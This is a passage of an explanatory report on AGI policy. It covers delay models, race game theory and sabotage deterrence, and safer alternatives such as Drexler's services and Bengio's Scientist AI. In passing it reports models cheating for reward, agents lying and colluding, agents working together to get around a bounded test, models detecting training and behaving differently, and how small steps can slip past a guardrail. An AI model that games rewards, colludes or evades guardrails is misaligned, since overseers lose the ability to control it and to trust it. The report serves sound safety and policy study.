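Counting deaths equally can overstate the benefit of speed. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure for one disease might give them ten more years, while extinction would take 40 from the average person. If AGI would cure diseases without stopping ageing, counting life-years instead of deaths lowers the threshold to about a quarter of its value. If it would stop ageing, the old would gain as much as the young, and counting deaths equally would be about right.

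Bostrom recommends such short waits partly because he simplifies the death rate. He turns a remaining lifespan of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which is more than three times the actual rate. The constant is right on average over a lifetime, but it is too high for the next few years because most people are still young. In his case of a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate lengthens the recommended wait from his published eight months to roughly eight to eleven years, depending on how fast the death rate climbs as today's population ages.

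This means that Bostrom's model can support much longer delays than the ones he is known for, even with its assumptions about longevity unchanged. His point that waiting kills people is unaffected. He is also right that the old and the sick have reasons to want AGI sooner than healthy young people do, since someone with a terminal illness may have only a year or two to live.

### What waiting buys

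Besides making the AI safer, delay can let people find out how dangerous it is before they commit to launching it. They can still launch next year if they wait, but they can't undo the launch of a fatal system. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value.

Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of being fatal, and a year of testing would reveal for certain whether it is. On Bostrom's figures, launching now gives people an average of 1,120 more years, which is 80% of the 1,400 they would get from a safe system. Waiting and launching only if the system is safe gives them about 1,100, because some people die during the year and there is a 20% chance that the survivors get only their ordinary 40 years. On these figures, even a perfect test isn't worth a year's delay, but with the actual death rate the two options are about equal.

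Either of two changes to the assumptions makes waiting a year better than launching now. If AGI would lengthen the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, waiting gives an expected 56 years and launching now gives 48. If engineers can use the year to repair a fatal system as well as detect it, waiting gives 1,366 years even on Bostrom's original figures. So the option not to launch is worth a lot only to people who think the present world is worth keeping. People who see ordinary life as a slow death sentence would value tests mainly for showing engineers what to fix.

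Real tests would be far less reliable. Bostrom models a test that a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would usually pass. He finds that testing still has some value, as long as whoever decides on the launch is willing to act on a bad result.

Some facts about a technology also emerge only when people use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes this learning by doing from learning by waiting. Waiting delays the benefits, but learning by doing is risky because society can't undo a technology once it has spread. The paper proposes a limit on how far a developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. It proves that this gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned, even if the developer gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does.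 The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit and aims to do what is best for everyone.

### When delay doesn't help

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during a pause, and a well-behaved superintelligence might have helped to prevent it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) treats this as the main drawback of delay. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when safety stops improving faster than background risk accumulates. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent. But these other dangers would have to be large to count strongly against a year's delay. If the yearly chance of extinction from everything except AI is 0.1%, and AGI would remove all of it, the cut in AI risk needed to justify that delay rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

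The AI that already exists is a bigger worry. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) divides the danger from AI into what comes from each advance in capability and what comes from each month that a capable model is in use. Slowing down leaves the advances the same size but adds months, so without progress on safety it increases the total danger. A complete pause in development stops the advances for a while, but the models already running stay dangerous.

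The answer then depends on how much safety a month of research produces, which Gan points out nobody has measured. In one scenario, based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, developing at full speed brings a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. Devoting all of a company's computing power to safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. To get the final model's danger under a set monthly ceiling, researchers would have to halve it almost six times, which would take about 17 months. The scenario allows 30 months in total, including a year of delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep the danger under the ceiling and still finish on time.

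Delay would be pointless if it brought no progress on safety. Under that assumption, in Bostrom's basic model, society should launch at once even if the risk of catastrophe is 95%, but never launch if it is 99%. With future years discounted at 3%, the switch from launching at once to never launching comes at a risk somewhere between 20% and 50%, where many serious estimates lie. So someone who believes that delay can't reduce the danger may have to give up AGI altogether rather than build it quickly. Whether added time improves safety in practice depends on what researchers would do with it.

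The probabilities are still guesses, and the models built on them are easy to get wrong. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses. More than a year later, Houlden found an error in the code behind the table of recommended pauses. With the corrected code, a pause is recommended in some cases.

It would be a mistake to abandon the calculations for that reason, because companies would then set the speed of development by default. Their leaders may not share the public's attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the few people who will decide have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, and Binder found that selfish actors would accept more danger than is good for humanity. A developer who expects a share of the profits and glory stands to gain more from success than the average person does, but both would lose at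 most their lives if it fails.

All these models also assume a single planner who can wait and still make the decision later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how businesses adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that waiting counts as an option only if whoever waits has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a real decision still to make. A company that holds back while a competitor finishes the same system may have none of these. It would lose its lead, and the people it had hoped to protect would be exposed to the system anyway.

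## Does rivalry force companies and states to race?

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international system for slowing AI down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories accepted that no lab could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

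Companies in one country can escape a race because their government can impose the same rule on all of them. Nobody can impose a rule on both the United States and China, so most of the argument about racing concerns states.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in a 2024 series of essays called Situational Awareness. He expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow about a year later, as *Summary of Situational Awareness* explains. Whoever owned the superintelligence could then advance every field of science and technology at once and build weapons nobody else could match. *The Free World Must Prevail*, his essay on geopolitics, warns that China is still in contention and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He feared a dictatorship that could never be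 overthrown, because superintelligent surveillance would catch any plot and no foreign army could intervene.

Aschenbrenner thought aligning superintelligence was difficult but probably achievable, and he used the difficulty as another reason to get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his view that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on alignment. A country with a rival close behind wouldn't have that time to spare. The leader could also use its strong position to negotiate international safety rules.

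In 2024, Amodei proposed a similar strategy, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and build military superiority, while sharing the benefits with countries that joined. Others have since cited rivalry as a reason to oppose a ban. After the 2025 statement against superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

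Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the four assumptions behind the case before attacking it:

1. Someone can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

Its supporters also argue that reaching AGI sooner would bring its benefits sooner. They add that researchers may need to study powerful AI before they can learn to align it, in which case slowing AI down would slow alignment research too.

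Anyone who accepts all four assumptions has a strong reason to race, even if they would prefer a world without AGI. They only have to believe that the rival will build it anyway and would use it worse.

### What the winner would get

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would bring a decisive advantage. A very advanced AI might overpower a country with today's models but not one whose AI is a single step behind. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories take time to build. The loser could also steal the winner's model. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

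Recursive self-improvement could still quickly open up a large lead. But the faster AI improves, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it, and an AI that nobody controls gives no country an advantage.

Aguirre lists four ways a race can end: an agreement or an outside force stops it, one side builds AGI and uses it to stop everyone else, the rivals destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks a nuclear-armed state that saw a rival about to win would try to steal or destroy the rival's system. If several states finished together, he thinks the result would be either war or AI in control. This leaves agreement as the only good ending. His argument is persuasive if nobody can control superintelligence, but weaker if somebody can, because the United States and the Soviet Union were nuclear-armed enemies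 for four decades without fighting each other directly.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless computing. That could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. It could already end up fighting China over Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips.

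They also find problems with the plan to win first and make AI safe afterwards. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then intimidate or defeat China, and then still want to use its lead to make AI safe. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark calls the race to build general AI a "suicide race". He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that everybody loses this race if either side finishes it. One reader replied that the dispute depends on whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Somebody who puts the risk of losing control at 5% and the risk of permanent authoritarian rule at 50% unless democracies win has good reason to race, but would have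 none if those figures were reversed.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

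A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

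s ≤ Δ/e

The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 over a bitter enemy (e = 1), it chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity fell to 0.3, the same lead would allow complete safety.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk before anyone knows which team is ahead. The table assumes that the teams are bitter enemies. At μ = 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as the most capable team gains from skill, while at μ = 4 skill matters more.

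| Teams and what they know | Risk of disaster, μ = 1 | Risk of disaster, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams that know all capabilities | 67% | 23% |
| Five teams that know all capabilities | 83% | 45% |
| Two teams that know none, even their own | 50% | 0% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. Teams that discover they are nearly tied cut their precautions drastically, whereas teams that know nothing about their position take moderate precautions, a result *Racing to the Precipice* calls surprising. The percentages aren't forecasts, since the model assumes that an AI built with no precautions always causes a disaster.

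Other research suggests that information about rivals' capabilities can also help. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because the teams in the older model choose only once and have no deal to protect. Firms that choose repeatedly can respond when a rival speeds up, but only if they notice. Publishing capabilities may therefore be harmful in an unrestrained race and necessary once rivals have agreed to slow down.

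People behave roughly as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is very different from government decision-making, but the result suggests that the country in second place may be harder to restrain than the leader.

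### A game between two states

A small example shows when rivalry makes racing the rational choice. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth +40 to a state, losing −40 and a catastrophe −200. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% when one state races and 20% when both do. A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 16, while the state that holds back has one of 0.9 × (−40) − 0.1 × 200 = −56. If both race, each has an expected payoff of −40. The table adds two more dangerous cases.

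| Chance of catastrophe with one racer / two | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 0 | +16 | −56 | −40 |
| 30% / 40% | 0 | −32 | −88 | −80 |
| 30% / 50% | 0 | −32 | −88 | −100 |

In the least dangerous case, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 16 rather than 0 if the other state holds back, and −40 rather than −56 if it races. Both therefore race and end up at −40, although both could have had 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to hold back don't solve it because each side gains by breaking them.

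At 30% and 40%, a state does best by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, the state would lose 32 by racing, so joint restraint is stable. If the rival races, holding back is slightly worse than racing too, so joint racing is also stable. Which outcome occurs depends on trust and on whether each state can check what the other is doing.

At 30% and 50%, holding back is best in every situation, even against a rival that is racing.

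A state facing a rival that holds back should race only if racing alone carries less than a one-in-six chance of catastrophe. Against a rival that is already racing, the total danger matters less than how much a second racer adds to it. If p is the chance of catastrophe with one racer, joining the race pays when

added chance of catastrophe < (1 − p)/5

At p = 30%, the limit is 14 percentage points. A second racer adds 10 points in the middle case, which is below the limit, and 20 in the last, which is above it, so the best choice changes.

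Holding back can require little trust in a rival. In the middle case, a state should hold back if it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival will too, because joining the race improves its position only from −88 to −80. If the risks were 20% and 25%, it would need to be more than 73% confident that its rival would hold back.

Partial progress on safety can make the outcome worse. If researchers cut the risks from 30% and 50% to 10% and 20%, both states switch from holding back to racing, and each state's payoff falls from 0 to −40. This complicates a proposal by Rendall and colleagues that countries share alignment methods with their rivals, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing still helps if the states would race anyway, or if the methods remove nearly all the danger.

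The result also depends on how bad a state thinks losing would be. Some officials may think defeat would be as bad as extinction, a view Cold War Americans summed up as "better dead than Red". If losing also counts as −200, a state should race whenever its rival does, however high the risk. Joint restraint is still stable at 30% and 50% risk, but each state now needs to be 65% confident that the other will hold back.

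### Does a worse catastrophe stop the race?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't. Two players each decide whether to deploy an AGI. Deployment costs I, the prize is V, and the AGI turns out safe with probability π. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of D. If the winner takes everything, then:

- the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the follower expects −(1 − π)D

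The difference between the payoffs from leading and following is πV − I. The catastrophe, D, cancels out because the follower suffers it too. A player who compares leading with following will therefore deploy as soon as V is greater than I/π, however bad D is.

With a cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and a catastrophe worth −200, leading beats following once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 62.5. Tan calls the gap between these numbers the "suicide region", where rational players deploy an AGI that they expect to leave them worse off. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. If the catastrophe is five times as bad, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5.

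Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race, in which waiting doesn't protect anyone. A country that doesn't strike first may avoid nuclear war altogether, so the worse that war would be, the stronger its reason to wait.

Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. Suppose a company thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Going first then cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 20 points if a catastrophe counts as −200. That is more than the 10 points it loses by deploying, so the company would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. So the people most worried about the danger may be the most eager to go first. Tan points to AI companies whose leaders say they must compete because others would be less careful.

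However, the cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival is certain to deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of catastrophe, whether or not the other state races. In the two-state game, a second racer then adds no danger, so joining a rival who races is always better. If a second racer makes the race more hurried or careless, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

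Timing also matters. Tan models the last stage of a race already under way. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, modelled the choice before a race begins and found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Together, the results suggest that rivals should agree early.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", won't slow the race, because the prize will be just as large. The Hugging Face attack is a small counterexample, since OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. But the pause was temporary, and a company can pause more easily when an incident has embarrassed only that company.

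Tan offers two remedies. The first is for the leader to share the gains. In the example above, the suicide region disappears if the leader promises the follower about 44% of them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the Armstrong model to such a promise, in which AI companies commit in advance to sharing enormous profits. The second remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI legally liable. That might restrain companies, but no court could collect from a superpower, and a state that had just gained a decisive advantage could break its promise to share.

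### When a moratorium serves both sides

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about states. They value a safe win at 1 and use C for the harm from losing control of superintelligence. In their model, a state that races moves faster but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses moves more slowly but is safe if it still wins. The result also depends on how far apart the rivals are, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

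This gives four "strategic worlds". For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with fairly little uncertainty, their formulas put the first three at these levels:

- **Preemption**, with C below about 1.6. Both states race because each fears the other's head start more than it fears catastrophe.
- **Trust**, with C between about 1.6 and 8.9. Each will pause if it expects the other to.
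- **Safe Harmony**, with C above about 8.9. Both pause whatever they expect.

The fourth world, **Subversion**, occurs only when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard has little chance of winning any other way. This fits the experiment in which players who were behind took more risks.

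Uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built makes pausing easier. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the two limits for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting brings a less reliable advantage. Each breakthrough that makes superintelligence look more achievable therefore makes a moratorium harder to sustain.

On this scale, the catastrophe in the two-state game counts as a loss of 2, just inside the Trust range. Someone who thinks extinction is a hundred times as bad as winning is good would put both states well inside Safe Harmony. Roussel and colleagues accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, but think growing concern about loss of control is creating more. Some of them, including Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

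Their model makes pausing look better than it would be in practice. It assumes that a state that pauses can still win, and that if it does, its superintelligence will be perfectly safe, but nobody knows how to build such a system. The model also assumes that the race ends when one side succeeds, although the loser might carry on and build a dangerous system.

Some of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers support their conclusion less well than their argument does. In the table that allows for their doubts about a decisive advantage, a state gets a payoff of 3 whether or not it races against a rival that holds back. Against a rival that races, it gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. On those numbers, racing is never the worse choice. They warn readers not to take the exact numbers seriously, and put more weight on the point that one country's race can start another's. If the rival will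 copy whatever a state does, the state gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing.

### Which game is the world in?

The answer depends partly on how dangerous people think AGI is. If the risk of extinction is 10% when both countries race and 5% when only one does, they face a prisoner's dilemma. That 10% is at the upper end of the median researcher's estimates in surveys. Christiano puts the risk at roughly 50% if AI is built as fast as possible. If both countries racing would bring that risk and one racing alone would bring 30%, restraint is each country's best choice. If one racing alone would already bring 45%, each country's best choice depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. So two governments can agree on how bad extinction would be and still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about how likely it is. If only one of them thinks the risk is high, it holds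 back and the other races.

Whether rivalry forces a race also depends on how close the rivals are. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were closing the gap with American models. Released models don't show the whole gap, though, because American companies have held back some of their strongest ones, and Chinese companies may have done the same.

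A three-month American lead, for example, would hardly be "healthy." It would probably be too short for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a leader that spent all of it on alignment would have about a sixth of the 17 months that safety research needed in Gan's scenario. It would also tempt both countries to cut corners, since a small gap between bitter enemies leads to very low safety in the Armstrong model.

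Part of the dispute is about how China stays so close. One possible way is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention accusations that developers have copied a competitor's model this way, and argue that distillation makes a large lead harder to gain.

If Chinese companies have kept up mainly by copying, the case for racing is weaker. A country that catches up by copying will slow down when there is less to copy, so an American slowdown would also slow China. Racing also wouldn't give the United States much of a lead unless it could stop the copying. If Chinese companies would have progressed almost as fast on their own, an American pause of a few months could put China ahead. Nobody outside those companies has good enough data to tell which is true, and both governments have reasons to prefer one answer.

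It is also unclear whether China is trying to win such a race. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons, and cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if governments believe the story. Chinese companies also publish the weights of their best models, and a government that expected those models to bring world domination would be unlikely to allow this.

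Some evidence supports the other side. Roussel and colleagues note that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion. One company's plan isn't enough to establish what the Chinese state intends, but an American official could reasonably worry about the plan. A Chinese official who read Aschenbrenner would have at least as much reason to worry.

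The fourth assumption behind the case for racing, that a rival is already racing or soon will be, is therefore unproven. It could easily become true, because a country that races to protect itself gives its rival a reason to race too.

### The threat of sabotage

A state could also threaten to sabotage its rival's project. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a form of deterrence based on that threat, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the idea, a state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would begin with covert sabotage and, if that failed, escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Each side would expect this response from the other, so neither would start trying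 to build superintelligence.

The threat works by making a state expect to lose from racing. Suppose racing lowers a state's payoff by 10 in the least dangerous version of the two-state game. A state that races alone still expects to gain 6. If its rival can destroy the project three times out of five before it finishes, and nothing else changes, the expected result falls to −3.6 and the state is better off not starting.

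The threat of attacks on data centres would delay the race, but probably not permanently. Attackers can find a huge data centre, but better algorithms and chips will reduce the need for one. Developers will also improve their security, perhaps with help from AI. If cyberattacks stopped working, attackers would have only missiles left, and a threat to fire missiles at a nuclear power is dangerous and hard to believe.

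The threat of sabotage could also make AI more dangerous. States would want systems that watch their rivals and push back against them, so developers might train AI to seek power. But the delay would give alignment researchers more time, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell which effect would be larger. They are also unsure whether deterrence or a race is more likely to end in nuclear war. They think sabotage would most deserve serious consideration if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage were imminent and nothing else could prevent it.

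A state would have to recognise that moment correctly. States can count missiles by satellite, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are much harder to measure, even for the people who build the models. From outside, a data centre training a superintelligence might look much like one running chatbots, so a frightened government could attack the wrong one.

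## What could be built instead, and would it stay under human control?

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for AGI, each without some feature of it. Aguirre's tool AI has less autonomy, generality or intelligence. Eric Drexler's services split the work among many limited systems, and Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" makes predictions without pursuing goals. The worry about each design is that someone will add the missing feature.

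### Tools with something missing

Aguirre would forbid only systems that score high on autonomy, generality and intelligence together. He doesn't claim that all other systems are safe, since a tool such as a chainsaw can still be dangerous, and he expects any system with two of the three properties to need careful management.

*Keep The Future Human* sets two conditions for human control. People must make the important decisions themselves, and wherever a system acts alone, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do. A guarantee means a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and a reason to believe it. For a popular product, that chance has to be tiny. Suppose an assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something forbidden each time it acts. If ten million people each have it take 20 actions a day, it will do something forbidden about 200 times a day.

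Aguirre hopes mathematical proof will give us reason to believe the number. Engineers could prove, for example, that a person can always shut a program down. They can already prove simple properties of short programs, and AI is making longer proofs practical, as Anthropic's work on 123 software libraries showed. But nobody knows how to write "this program never manipulates its user" as a formula, so proofs suit the ordinary software around a model better than the model itself.

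Some limits on AI systems are much easier to undo than others. A developer would have to train a new model to make a chess engine general, but could make a chatbot autonomous just by writing a loop that feeds each answer back in and lets the model run commands. The most useful kind of tool, a general and highly capable adviser, is therefore also the easiest to turn into an agent.

### Many services instead of one system

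In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler started from how people already use AI. They order a particular piece of work, such as a translation or a circuit design, and each job has a defined task, a budget and an end. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of such services could do everything an AGI could, although no single system in it would have a long-term goal. A city that wanted a bridge could get designs from one service and load calculations from another, and its engineers would choose among the designs.

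The same approach could speed up AI research. Some services would propose algorithms and others would test them, while people decided what to adopt. AI could then improve quickly without any system rewriting itself. To prevent systems from colluding to deceive people, Drexler would use systems trained in different ways to check one another, and would restrict how they communicate.

The Hugging Face attack shows that giving each system a limited job isn't enough, since OpenAI's agents worked together to get around a bounded test. But most of the attack came from a single research model, so the agents lacked the variety that Drexler's plan relies on.

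People or an AI planner must also combine the services. If people do it, a large project may need thousands of handovers. If an AI planner does it, the planner and its services together behave much like an agent. Customers also have a reason to prefer a single general model, because it keeps track of the whole job, whereas separate services lose information at each handover.

### An AI that only predicts

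Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the fault lies in how companies train their models. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he argues that models get unwanted goals from learning to imitate text by people who had goals of their own, as well as from being rewarded for high scores.

His alternative is a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the system's safety.

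Developers would begin by relabelling the training data. If a company's press release says that its drug works, the data would record that the company said so, and leave open whether the drug works. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would count as facts. The predictor then treats the press release as evidence to explain. Suppose 10% of such drugs work, and companies announce success for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. The chance that this drug works, given the announcement, is

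(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

An ordinary language model learns instead to write more text like the press release.

Developers would train Bengio's predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. If a forecaster were rewarded whenever a bank run it predicted took place, training would favour forecasts that frightened depositors, because publishing the forecast could cause the run. The predictor would also keep no memory between questions, because a system that carried its own outputs forward would start to become an agent.

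For hard questions, a second component, the "Explainer", would suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor would estimate how likely each one is to be true, and people could inspect the chain of reasoning.

If somebody wanted the system to act, separate code would propose an action and the predictor would serve as a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor would forecast what the patch might do, and the guardrail would block it if the odds of harm rose by more than a set factor. The paper treats the guardrail as one layer of protection, alongside independent checks and operational controls. Those other layers matter because the guardrail can't block an action that an agent takes without submitting it for review.

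### How strong is the safety argument?

Bengio and colleagues consider all the predictors that training might produce, and sort them into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm above an agreed limit. They prove that

chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

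Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. There is a fairly good case that C is small, because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers, and so does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

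The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users before serious harm occurred. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

But mistakes may well have a common cause. If 1% of predictors have a single flaw that hides this type of harm, 1% of them make all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem doesn't assume independence and that their figure is only illustrative. Without independence, though, we have much less reason to think R is tiny.

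Small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail blocks any step that raises the odds of harm by more than 20%, and an agent takes 50 steps that each raise them by 10%. The guardrail lets every step through, but the odds rise 117-fold, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm becomes about one in ten. The proof assumes that the whole sequence stays within the limit, and engineers would have to check that assumption separately for each real system.

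LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also acknowledges that the argument covers only the chance that the predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor. In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter liked the direction but doubted that it gave any real assurance of safety. An honest predictor could still give someone accurate instructions for building a dangerous agent.

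Even so, the design has an advantage over current practice because it removes a known cause of bad behaviour instead of trying to train the behaviour away.

### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. In July 2026 it had about 40 staff and hadn't decided what its final product would be, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). That month LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia. In September, Canada and Germany gave LawZero C$300 million, partly for its own computing infrastructure, as reported in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

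Its published results are mostly theory. The 2026 proof lists requirements for relabelling the data but doesn't provide a finished method, and it leaves most of the testing to future work. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

LawZero has also run experiments on existing models. In one, described on its *Research* page, researchers switched off some of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off activity in this way during training, so a model might detect that it is in training and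 behave differently afterwards. That helps to explain why LawZero wants a new training method, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

Bengio told CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* that LawZero had shifted to shorter-term goals after AI advanced faster than he expected. It now wants to show soon that models can be trained in another way that doesn't almost always lead them to cheat for reward. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bengio also said that the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the 2026 proof leaves the safety of such agents to later research.

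Wiblin reports that critics worry Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because frontier models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. A guardrail might cost less to build than a full rival to Claude or GPT, but it still has to understand the plans it judges. A predictor far less capable than the agent it supervises could miss the danger in a clever plan.

### Searching for a drug in two ways

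A laboratory looking for a drug that stops lung scarring could give the whole search to an autonomous agent. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes early systems of this kind. They form hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to start the next round.

An AI used as a tool would make suggestions, and people would decide. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this for Scientist AI, which would weigh competing theories and look for the experiments that best distinguish between them. Suppose it considers two proteins, A and B, equally likely to be the cause of the scarring. Blocking A in a dish of cells reduces scarring 90% of the time if A is the cause and 10% of the time if B is. On average, that experiment would provide 0.53 bits of information, out of the 1 bit needed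 to settle the question. Another experiment, with corresponding rates of 60% and 50%, would provide only 0.007 bits. The system would recommend blocking A, and the scientists would decide whether to do it.

| Stage | Autonomous agent | Tool arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the disease and budget | People decide | People decide |
| Choose the protein to attack | Agent decides | AI ranks the options, scientists choose |
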